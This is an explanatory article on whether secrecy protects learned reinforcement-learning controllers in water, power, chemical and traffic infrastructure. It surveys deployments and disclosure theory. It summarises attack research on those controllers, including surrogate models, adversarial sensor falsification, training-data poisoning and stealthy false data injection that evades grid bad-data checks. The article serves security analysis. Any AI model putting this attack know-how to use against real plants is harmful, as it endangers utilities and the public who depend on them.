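# Security through obscurity for learned control systems in critical infrastructure

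## Learned controllers in infrastructure and what their operators conceal

Security through obscurity means relying mainly on hiding a system's design to protect it. In computer security the phrase is usually a criticism, because most engineers accept Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. The practice now extends to learned control systems, which help run some power grids, water works, traffic signals and chemical plants. These controllers acquire their rules for turning measurements into actions through training, usually reinforcement learning, instead of having a programmer write them. Vendors and operators keep many details of these controllers secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly in the hope that an attacker who cannot study a controller cannot plan against it. How far that hope is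 justified depends on what they hide, and a learned controller has more parts to hide than an ordinary one.

### A water tank under control

In a town's water system, a pump fills a tank and the town's taps drain it. A sensor measures the water level, a controller uses that measurement to compute how fast the pump should run, and the pump's motor (the actuator) carries out the command. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. Control engineers use "plant" to mean the physical process being controlled, which here is the tank with its pipes and customers. The controller typically runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and breakers.

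A plant model is a mathematical description of how the plant responds. For the tank it fits on one line:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

If a water tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, a pump adds 60 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 40, the water rises 20 centimetres an hour. Anyone who knows the floor area and can estimate the two flows can model the water level.

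The crudest hand-written rule starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. Industry mostly uses something finer, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which according to *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) covers more than 95% of industrial controllers. A PID controller takes the error e, the gap between the wanted level and the measured one, and sets

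pump speed = K₁ × e + K₂ × (accumulated past error) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

An engineer picks the three constants, and a colleague can read them and work out what the pump will do.

Now suppose the utility also wants to buy its electricity when it is cheap. Under reinforcement learning nobody writes the rule. An engineer writes a reward, a score for each time step: say, minus the cost of the electricity used, and minus a further 100 points whenever the level leaves the band between 2 and 4 metres. A training program then tries out a policy, u = π(s; θ), on a simulated tank for thousands of simulated days. Here s is the observation (level, hour, electricity price), u is the pump speed, and θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. After each batch of trials the program shifts θ so as to raise the expected total reward

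J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The outcome might be a policy that fills the tank at night and lets it fall through the morning peak, though nobody programmed it to.

Engineers usually train a policy on a simulator because letting an untrained one experiment on a real plant is often not feasible. The trained policy can then run without the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) presents this as an advantage over older pump optimisers, which need a hydraulic model of the network while they run, whereas the trained agent needs only measurements.

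Learned controllers differ from PID controllers in two ways that matter for security. First, the control rule consists of thousands of numbers, which engineers cannot read the way they read a PID controller's three constants. Second, the controller tends to stay within the safe band but is not guaranteed to, because standard reinforcement learning represents physical limits only as penalties in the reward.

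### Controllers in service

The clearest case of a trained policy controlling valves directly is at ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A policy did this for 35 days from 17 January 2022 without operators taking over. Yokogawa (2023), the equipment maker behind the system, announced in March 2023 that the plant had formally adopted it and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in operation for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

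The policy at Yokkaichi has direct but narrow control. The two companies built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. Operators then spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. After that, the policy controlled the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-outs) stayed active, and an operator could switch the policy off. Control Global reported that the ENEOS manager who presented the project said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

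Google's data-centre cooling has a similar arrangement at a larger scale. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a cloud system that takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, uses neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted action back to the building. A local control system checks each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out, and staff can leave AI control at any time. Gamble and Gao reported an average energy saving of around 30%. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still described the system in the present tense in January 2026, but Google's detailed account of what the system is allowed to do dates from 2018.

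Water utilities adopted the technique more recently. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reported on Drayton Valley, Alberta, where software from the startup RL Core Technologies helps run the drinking-water plant. It sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump so that filters can catch them. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that the agent changes the dosing setpoints by itself within guardrails that operators manage, that chemical costs fell by 13%, and that the response time to changing raw water fell from twelve hours to one. In 2026 the company launched a general product. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the software starts from a year or two of plant records and keeps learning while it runs.

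Grid operators have mostly kept such tools in an advisory role. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* gives the example of GridOptions, which makes recommendations to a human at the transmission operator TenneT. Since May 2025, however, an autopilot at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has been activating balancing energy (power bought at short notice to hold the grid at 50 hertz) without waiting for an operator. Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that staff check the results and keep an overview. The autopilot uses machine learning to forecast how much balancing energy the grid will need and optimisation software to pick the offers, so an attacker trying to mislead it would target the forecast.

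Traffic control is the exception. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose signal phases. They reported that it manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day, and they made the model publicly available to download.

Almost all these performance figures come from the firms that sell or run the systems. For cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Secrecy is part of the reason. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google's earlier and often repeated figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy, was criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

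### What there is to hide

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) observe in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that grid operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm, and that firms treat the inner control loops of many devices, including solar inverters, as trade secrets. The algorithm is only one of the things an operator might conceal, and the table covers each of them for the water tank. The integrator is the contractor who connects the vendor's controller to the plant.

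| Item | What it is for the tank | Who necessarily sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn level, hour and price into a pump speed | The vendor; whoever administers the computer that runs the policy, or its backups |
| Architecture | The size and shape of the network and the list of its inputs | The vendor; anyone who can open the model file; for the inputs, the integrator |
| Code | The program that reads the sensors, runs the policy and applies limits | The vendor; the integrator for the interfaces; the operator may hold only a compiled copy |
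| Training algorithm | The method that adjusts the weights | The vendor; everyone, if the vendor or a partner university has published it |
| Reward | The scores for electricity cost and for leaving the safe band | The vendor; the operator's engineers, at least for the aims behind it |
| Training data | Past levels, flows and pump speeds | The operator, whose plant produced them; the vendor |
| Plant model | Floor area, pump capacity, the pattern of demand | The operator; the firm that designed the plant; the vendor, if it trains on a simulator |
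| Sensor layout | Where the gauges sit and which of them feed the policy | The operator, the integrator and maintenance crews; visitors, in part |
| Operating logs | The running record of measurements and pump speeds | The operator; a vendor with remote access; in rough form, anyone who can watch the plant |

Items lower in the table are known to more people and are harder for their owners to change. A vendor can train new weights if the old ones leak, at some expense, but a town whose tank dimensions leak cannot cheaply replace the tank. Even new weights may restore little secrecy, since a policy retrained with the same reward on the same plant may well behave much like the old one.

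Where the weights are stored also matters. Google's controller runs in Google's cloud, so few outsiders have access to the weights, but sensor readings and commands must travel between the cloud and the building. RL Core's *Who We Are*, by contrast, advertises an agent that runs on the customer's premises. This keeps the traffic local but puts a copy of the policy in every plant that buys the agent, in the care of whoever maintains the computers there.

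Firms also disclose a good deal in the ordinary course of business. Yokogawa named its training algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, in a press release. The release also quoted Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with the company, calling the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. Yokogawa published no formula for the reward, but its stated aims (steady level, good product, maximum use of waste heat) give an outsider most of what is needed for a first guess at it. Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* describes the autopilot as a set of interconnected machine-learning and optimisation modules and asks for strong Python. Another, *Intern Machine Learning & Automation (80-100%)*, lists forecasting balancing demand as a task for the learned models. The project's own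 page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, states which type of reserve the operator uses first and which it saves for critical situations. These disclosures don't reveal the models' weights, but they mean that an attacker rarely has to start without any information about the system.

### What attackers know and where they strike

Security researchers call an attacker who knows a controller's internals and can read its weights a white-box attacker, and one without that access a black-box attacker. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) use the white-box attacker in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* to establish an upper bound on the risk. They think a well-resourced white-box attacker could plausibly exist, because the weights might come from a compromised backup server, an employee, or a low-privilege account on the machine that runs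 the policy.

The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different levels of access, and it can make an attacker sound more ignorant than it is. Chen and colleagues describe a minimal-information attacker, with no model of the grid or of the algorithm. But it can see the controller's observations and submit trial inputs to the policy to see what action it returns, which is considerable access in a real control room. The black-box attacker in the work of Broda-Milian and colleagues has only historical records of observations and actions. Someone who can only watch the site from outside and take notes has even less. None of these three attackers uses the policy's weights, so concealing the weights does not stop any of them.

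An attacker who has records but no weights can build a surrogate, a stand-in for the hidden controller. For the tank, the attacker would train a network on a few months of levels and pump speeds until it imitates the real policy, then search for a false level reading that makes the copy stop the pump. An attack transfers if it was developed on one controller and also works on another. If attacks transfer well from surrogates to the originals, hiding the weights adds little protection.

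However, an attacker cannot move water with knowledge alone. The attacker also needs access to something, and how much concealment matters depends on what that is.

In false data injection, an attacker falsifies the policy's inputs without changing the policy. For example, if a tank is nearly empty but the falsified reading is 3.5 metres, the policy acts as it should for a nearly full tank. Falsifications this large also work against hand-written rules. An attacker who knows a learned policy may also find small falsifications that an operator or alarm would not notice but that still change the policy's action greatly. Concealing the policy makes the most sense as a defence against these small falsifications.

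An attack on training corrupts the data, the reward or the simulator before the policy goes into service, or replaces the finished weights. The attacker needs access to the vendor's or the operator's systems, and with it can probably read much of what the vendor was hiding. If an agent keeps learning from live sensor data, as RL Core's product does, an attack on its inputs can also corrupt its training.

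The last possibility is to take over the computer that hosts the policy. Whoever controls that machine can ignore the policy and send commands directly to the pump, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent this attack. The attacker still needs to know enough about the plant to tell what the pump does and which command would cause harm. Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that intruders in industrial networks are already collecting this knowledge by copying configuration files and alarm data and working out how the physical processes run.

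### Three claims about concealment

The boldest claim for concealment is that an operator who keeps the controller's internals secret needs to do little else to protect it. This would be false if attackers without the internals could cause damage on a similar scale by using surrogate models, exploiting knowledge of the plant, or bypassing the policy altogether.

A more modest claim is that concealment makes an attack harder when an operator adds it to other protections. The added difficulty can be measured, for example, in months of recorded data, in trial inputs, or in the size of the falsification an attacker needs, since a larger one is more likely to be noticed. Concealment helps the defender less if an attacker can do the extra work once and reuse it at every plant with the same product than if the attacker must repeat it at each site.

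Critics of concealment argue that it leaves the operator worse off. Outside researchers cannot find faults in a controller they cannot examine, and a town that buys a sealed product may know less about its own pump than a determined intruder does. This can be true even if secrecy also slows attackers. If secrecy delayed an attacker by three weeks but prevented the one review that would have found the flaw, the operator would have to decide whether the delay was worth more than the review.

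## Why security engineers distrust secret designs, and when secrecy helps

Cryptographers debated secret designs long before learned controllers existed. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher, including that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later turned this into a design assumption: "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount this history in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* and credit Shannon with linking it to provable security, which they say underpins all of today's cryptographic research.

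Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it open design. In a paragraph that Shostack reprints in *Friday Star Wars*, they advise designers to rely on attackers not having a particular key or password, and never on attackers not knowing the mechanism. They add that an open design lets reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical user check that the system is good enough before relying on it.

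Suppose a utility guards the remote login to a pumping station with a password and an odd, undocumented login procedure that a contractor wrote. Two operators know the password. They can change it in a minute if it leaks, and if it consists of ten random letters and digits, an attacker faces about 840 million billion possibilities. But the contractor's present and former staff know the login procedure, as do technicians at every other utility that bought it, and changing it means rewriting and retesting software at each site. Nobody can calculate how long it will stay secret. Because few people outside the contractor have read it, a mistake in it may also go unnoticed for years until an attacker looks for one.

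### Whether a controller's weights are a design or a key

A learned controller's weights look somewhat like a key, because they are a long string of numbers in a file and the rest of the software does nothing useful without them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, offers a better test of whether they can be treated as one. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, but generally only if the defender can easily generate a new secret after a leak and an attacker cannot extract the secret by querying the system.

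Weights meet the first condition poorly. The vendor can train new ones, but someone must then check them. Checking took six months at Yokkaichi, and a plant that took the same care each time would be very slow to change its secret. The new weights might also not help much. Papernot (2018) notes in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that different models often share a large part of their errors, so a false reading that fooled the old policy may well fool its replacement.

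They do little better on the second. A policy reveals something about itself every time it acts, whereas a good cipher's messages reveal nothing useful about the key. Carlini and colleagues give a simple example of a bad secret, in which the defender adds a fixed random quantity to a network's output. Anyone who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover that quantity by subtraction. For the water tank, a vendor who secretly shifted every pump speed by 3% would hide very little.

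An attacker can learn only a limited amount by watching, though. Papernot considers an attacker who sends carefully chosen inputs to a model and records the answers, and few outsiders can do that to a working plant. If the tank always stays between 2 and 4 metres, an observer can learn almost nothing from its logs about what the policy would do at 1 metre. Extraction from a plant may therefore be slower and less complete than from a public web service.

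On balance, the weights should be treated as part of the design rather than as a key. A controller can still have real keys, such as the passwords and cryptographic keys that protect its commands. Fresh randomness can also act as a key. If the tank had five level gauges and the controller randomly chose three to trust each hour, an attacker could know the list of gauges and the odds without knowing which three were chosen. Carlini and colleagues say that such randomness follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so long as the defender assumes that the attacker knows the odds.

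Hall and colleagues point to two ways in which trained systems fit the old distinction poorly. First, ordinary software keeps a fairly clear line between the program and the private data it processes, but training data shapes a model's behaviour, so full openness about a controller might expose customers' records. Second, people may start to game the measure a system optimises once they know it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where disclosure does not normally make a system less useful for its purpose. Gaming hardly matters for a tank controller, since nobody is competing to influence its decisions. It could matter for a grid controller that chooses among offers from power producers, who would have reason to shape their offers to a known reward.

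### The principle in machine-learning research

Papernot applied each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning and concluded, on open design, that secrecy gains the defender little. An insider may leak the model, or someone who owns a device that contains it may reverse-engineer the device's software. Even an attacker who sees only the model's answers can build a surrogate.

The failure of a defence called gradient masking illustrates the point. An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its gradient, which shows what small change to the input would alter the output most. Gradient masking made this gradient useless, so the standard attacks stopped working, but the network still made the same kinds of mistake. Attackers trained a second network with a usable gradient, found inputs that fooled it, and used them against the original network.

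Carlini and colleagues wrote after a run of such failures, in which most proposed defences were broken soon after publication. They argue that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works, because it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret even when the attacker has no direct access to the model. They consider it a bare minimum for a defence to stop an attacker who does not know it exists, and they do not treat this as evidence that it will withstand later attacks. A defence that survives a properly conducted white-box test should also survive less-informed attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

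Their second argument for testing with full knowledge applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A tester who can read the system and search deliberately for its worst case has a much better chance. An operator who searches for false readings that an attacker could send may also find gauge faults that would cause the same overflow by accident.

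Research on learned controllers still follows Kerckhoffs's principle, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did in 2024 by assuming a white-box attacker. Studies that give the attacker less knowledge, as Chen and colleagues did, don't contradict the principle when they aim to demonstrate an attack, because an attack that succeeds with less knowledge is more worrying. In a paper that proposes a defence, however, limiting the attacker's knowledge makes the defence look stronger than it is. Commercial practice is further from the principle. Hall and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI companies generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train, and that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities. Outside researchers may therefore have no way to carry out the test the principle calls for.

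### When hiding a design helps

Concealment still has some value, and not all of its critics deny this. Hall and colleagues call the intuition behind it "in a technical sense correct". If a vendor builds in every good protection available and then declines to explain the result, an attacker has to work out how the system operates before looking for a weakness. They object to relying on that extra work, which can create a false sense of security. They also object to the long-run effects of opacity on design quality, but they do not ask anyone to publish every detail.

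In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to determine when the extra work is worth having. He starts from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships", and asks how much each disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, which the table illustrates with examples from the water tank.

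| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the tank's address | Open source: a flaw in a program that attackers can already download and test |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the hours when nobody watches the control room | Information sharing: an unknown flaw in a controller that fifty towns use |

Most of the disagreement is over how much attackers gain. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the second if the first climbs out, friends were watching, or somebody posts a map. Secrecy therefore loses value as attackers repeat their attempts, learn from them and tell one another. It works poorly for firewalls and mass-market software on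 all three counts, since attempts take almost no effort and every copy is the same.

Some secrets survive repeated attacks better than others. Swire expects secrecy about surveillance to last longer than secrecy about traps, because a burglar can pass a concealed camera many times without learning where it is. Similarly, a utility might keep its alarm thresholds secret for longer than its control policy, because every pump command reveals something about the policy, while a silent alarm gives attackers no visible response to learn from. A defender can also use fresh randomness to keep changing what is hidden.

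Where a plant belongs in this scheme depends largely on whether an attacker can practise. Aitel (2004), in an exchange with Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as many times as the attack requires. Swire answered that this isn't true when the software runs on somebody else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Both points apply to learned controllers. Outsiders can hardly practise on a policy that stays in Google's cloud, and a clumsy experiment on a live plant might set off alarms. But anyone who obtains a copy from a customer's premises can rehearse on a simulator for months without touching the plant.

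Swire also considers how easily defenders can talk to each other in private. An army can identify its own people and order them to fix something, and a national transmission operator is in a similar position. Disclosure does more good where many unrelated parties use a system and nobody can reach all of them without also reaching attackers, as with several hundred small water utilities that have the same controller.

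Many vendors keep secrets for reasons unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive. A trade secret may be worth keeping for that reason even if it does nothing for the plant's security.

### What a secret design adds to an attacker's bill

Some invented figures show why it matters how many plants share a controller. Let n sites run the same one. A successful attack on any site is worth V to the attacker, each attack costs c, and working out the hidden design costs d, which the attacker pays only once. Then

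profit = n × (V − c) − d

and attacking pays when V − c > d/n. Take V = $1 million and c = $0.2 million, so that each attack yields $0.8 million before the cost of learning the design.

| Cost of learning the design (d) | Sites (n) | d/n | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 1 | $2m | −$1.2m |
| $2m | 3 | $0.67m | +$0.4m |
| $0.2m | 1 | $0.2m | +$0.6m |

When d is $2 million, a single site is safe but three are not. If better reverse-engineering tools lower d to $0.2 million, even a single site is worth attacking. As a vendor's product spreads, the vendor has to keep making the design harder to discover to deter attacks, and at fifty sites d would have to reach $40 million. Protections that raise c, the cost of each attack, don't need to be strengthened as sites are added. If every attack cost more than $1 million, none would be profitable at any number of sites. Separate keys for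 each site raise c because stealing one does not open the others.

The formula overstates the benefit of secrecy in some respects. An attacker who takes over the computer that hosts the policy does not need the design, so d is zero. Attackers may also not have to pay for the knowledge separately, since one may sell it to others. And the formula fits criminals better than states, because a government preparing for war might spend $2 million on the design to black out one city for one night, whether or not the attack made money.

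In other respects, the formula understates the value of secrecy. After the first attack, the remaining sites may repair the flaw or switch to manual control, so the attacker may not profit from all n. Plants also differ in their pipes and pumps. If an attacker has to study each plant separately, c should include that work, and a shared controller is worth less to the attacker than the table suggests.

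### Why openness can help both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued that publishing a design lets attackers find flaws faster but also lets defenders find and remove them faster. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes his 2002 proof that the two effects cancel exactly under standard assumptions.

The argument comes from the theory of software testing. Let Eᵢ be the rate at which random tests trigger flaw i. The chance that the flaw survives t hours of testing is then e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the easy flaws first, and in a large system the remaining flaws together cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Roughly, a product needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run 10,000 hours between failures.

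Hiding the source code makes each flaw take λ times as long to find. If λ is 5, testers who also work without the source get only 2,000 hours' worth of testing out of their 10,000 hours. An attacker who could read the code would then need about 2,000 hours to find a way in, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, which is back to about 10,000 hours. In symbols, the testers' handicap raises the failure rate to λK/t, and the attacker's handicap lowers it back to K/t.

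The cancellation requires that neither side has the source. If the vendor's staff test with the source and attackers search without it, secrecy improves security by the factor λ. Anderson doesn't expect this to last for mass-market software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the insiders did, even with λ as high as 100. A controller for chemical plants doesn't have that many outside testers, so a vendor that tests one thoroughly in-house and keeps it closed might keep most of its advantage. This is a better argument for secrecy than the usual appeals to common sense. The advantage is still modest, since Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. An attacker would need a few times longer to find a flaw, and only until the design leaked.

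The theorem also assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, and that people find them at random and fix each one immediately. Learned controllers fit these assumptions poorly. The false readings that mislead a policy probably come in families, so that one discovery leads to the next, and Anderson lists correlated flaws among the things that upset the balance. Plants also don't install every repair immediately. Delay matters in ordinary software too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure of a vulnerability, though according to LSE's account of the findings, they also ended sooner and their total number was about the same.

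Another of Anderson's calculations is discouraging for defenders of both open and closed systems. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who needs only one can expect to find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours testing has a 0.1% chance of having already found that flaw. A neural network that accepts dozens of continuous sensor readings may be a system of this kind. If it is, search and repair will not rid it of harmful inputs, whether its weights are published or hidden.

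### Attackers of limited skill

Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed a very capable enemy. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, observes that modern cryptography has relaxed only part of this assumption. It assumes that attackers have limited computing power, so a code can be safe if breaking it would take a million years. But it still treats them as perfect programmers who will find any attack that exists, while real attackers have to think of the attack first.

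Pavlovic uses game theory to restate the difference between a lock and a key. The key is like a poker player's cards, and the lock is like the player's type, which is how that person tends to play. Kerckhoffs tells defenders to protect the cards and assume that everyone knows the type. Pavlovic replies that good poker players hide both, and that a defender can improve the odds by studying the opponent's habits while obscuring its own. Child-proof locks, for example, have no key and keep toddlers out because toddlers don't know the trick.

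DVD copy protection shows the limits of secrecy. Every disc has to carry its own decryption key to play, so the protection consists of putting the key where most owners won't look. This stopped most people, who were unsophisticated, but did little against experts. Such protection would serve infrastructure operators poorly, because they worry about the few capable attackers at least as much as the many incapable ones, and a single expert can package an attack for others to use.

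Pavlovic's more ambitious proposal assumes that the attacker can read the system, since he concedes that reverse engineering works too well for anyone to depend on its difficulty. He hopes to make it hard to get from reading a system to inventing an attack on it, a difficulty he calls logical complexity. His example is a system that nobody could break without producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem about the limits of computation. The idea remains a sketch, with no method for building such systems. It would be compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the defender could publish the design.

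### Hiding the defences

Game theorists who study homeland security ask whether defenders should reveal how they have spent their protection budget. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium*, modelled a defender who moves first and can tell the truth, lie or keep quiet. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) explain in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* that the best choice depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows everything relevant about the defender, such as its costs and how much it values the target, the defender does at least as well by telling the truth, provided that honesty costs no more than secrecy. If the defender has private information, secrecy or deception can be strictly better.

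Secrecy can help because it lets a weak defender pass for a strong one. Suppose half the towns in a region have good defences, so that an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and half have poor ones, where it succeeds 60% of the time. A successful attack is worth $1 million to the attacker, and each attempt costs $0.4 million. If every town describes its defences honestly, attackers choose the weak ones and make an average profit of $0.2 million per attempt. If every town keeps quiet, an attack on a random town succeeds 35% of the time and brings in $0.35 million on average, which is less than it costs. This protection is easily lost, because once the strong towns start advertising their defences, attackers can guess that the quiet ones are weak.

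The benefit of secrecy may also be short-lived. Zhuang and colleagues extended the model to several rounds, with the defender choosing in each between lasting investments and short-term measures such as patrols. If the attacker can see at the start of each round what the defender did in the last one, secrecy or deception helps the defender for at most one round, because the attacker then knows which type of defender it faces. If past choices stay hidden, the benefit can last longer. The study's numerical examples, which use two types of defender, show that secrecy can be the better choice but not how often it is.

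Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) add that secrecy can limit the harm from a defender's own mistakes. A government that announces its defences has to guess which targets terrorists want most. If it guesses wrong, it may overspend on some targets and leave others undefended. In their model, a government that keeps its defences secret defends every target to some extent.

These defenders hide the current state of their protections, such as where the guards are or which sites got money this year. They can change those arrangements far more easily than a vendor can change a controller. The models therefore give a utility better grounds for keeping its patrol times and alarm settings secret than for refusing to let anyone examine its control policy.

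## What control theory says about an attacker who starts without a model

Engineers routinely build plant models from scratch by recording a plant's inputs and outputs and fitting equations to the records, a practice called system identification. An attacker who starts without a model can use the same methods if they can read the same signals. How much protection an operator gains by concealing a controller therefore depends on how long the fitting takes and how accurate the model has to be.

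### Knowledge and access

In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), Teixeira, Shames and colleagues rate attackers separately on what they know, which signals they can read and which they can alter. The knowledge rating covers the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when measurements stray too far from a plant model's predictions. They staged four attacks on a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks and two pumps, which a remote computer controlled over a wireless network. The table also includes the covert attack, which they discuss but did not stage.

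| Attack | Knowledge needed | Signals read | Signals altered | Result on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | None | Sensor signals, by blocking them | 90% packet loss; no significant change in the levels |
| Replay of old readings during a theft of water | None for the replay; rough layout of the pipes for the theft | One sensor | The same sensor, plus a tap opened by hand | A tank emptied within 80 seconds, no alarm |
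| Zero dynamics | Exact plant model; nothing about controller or detector | None | Both pump commands | A tank emptied after 25 seconds, alarm only afterwards |
| Bias injection | How the controlled plant and the detector settle after a constant error | None | One pump command, one sensor | A tank overflowed after 155 seconds, no alarm |
| Covert attack | Everything | All | All | Not staged |

Concealing the controller would not have stopped the denial of service, the replay or the zero-dynamics attack. The zero-dynamics attack works because the internal state of some plants can change without affecting any sensor reading. An attacker who knows the plant exactly can choose pump commands that produce such a change, whatever controller is running. Bias injection depends on the controller, but Teixeira and colleagues show that it does not require a perfect model.

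Concealment limits only what an attacker knows at first. It does not stop anyone from altering signals, and an attacker who can read signals for long enough can work out much of what the operator hid.

### False data injection on a power grid

Power grids provide the best-studied example. A transmission operator receives thousands of meter readings, some of them wrong, and has to infer the condition of the whole network from them. State estimation does this by finding the condition that best fits all the readings. In simplified form,

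z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state of the grid, e is the meters' error, and the matrix H describes how the network's layout and lines turn a state into readings. The estimator compares the actual readings with those its best-fitting state implies. If the differences are too large, it reports bad data.

Suppose one line brings power to a junction and two lines carry it away. The meters show 80 megawatts arriving and 30 and 50 leaving. If an attacker raises only the 30 reading, to 40, the estimator detects an error because 40 and 50 do not add up to 80. If the attacker also raises the arriving reading to 90, the three readings agree and the falsification passes the test. In general, a falsification a passes the test if a = Hc for some c, because the readings are then the same as if the true state had shifted by c.

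*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) was the first paper to present this attack. An attacker who controlled enough meters could shift the estimated state by any amount without detection. A learned controller that takes its observations from the estimator would then act on a false state, no matter how well its owner had hidden the weights.

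Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014), in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, removed the attacker's need to know H, which had seemed to leave a role for concealment. The attacker needs only the set of combinations of readings that H can produce. At the junction, anyone who records the meters for a while will notice that one reading always equals the sum of the other two, even without knowing anything about the lines.

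Kim and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of two standard grids, with 14 and 118 buses (the nodes where lines meet). Their attackers learned the pattern from 1,000 recorded snapshots and distorted the state estimate about as much as attackers who knew H. On the larger grid, reading about 2% of the sensors was enough. The simulations used the full nonlinear equations, although the attackers planned with the linear approximation.

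The attacker still needed partial knowledge of the local layout to choose which few sensors to read. It also needed a good deal of access, since the main attack on the small grid altered 14 meters. Kim and colleagues also developed a data-framing attack that alters fewer meters. It deliberately triggers the bad-data test but makes unaltered meters look faulty, so the estimator discards their readings and keeps some of the false ones.

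Lakshminarayana, Kammoun and colleagues found in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) that the earlier methods worked poorly when the attacker had only a short period of measurements. They then designed a method that still passed the test with high probability. According to *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021), many of the methods work only if the measurements contain no errors worse than Gaussian noise, though some newer ones can handle missing values and gross errors. In *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021), Higgins, Zhang and colleagues recovered the grid's layout and line parameters from power flows alone, and concluded that the older assumption of a fully informed attacker had been reasonable.

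Islam (2026) warns in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* that studies exaggerate what an attack can do when they overlook a difficulty for intruders who control only some of the sensors. These intruders have to keep their false readings consistent with the true ones that still reach the estimator. But this difficulty comes from the intruder's limited access, and it would remain if the operator published the grid model.

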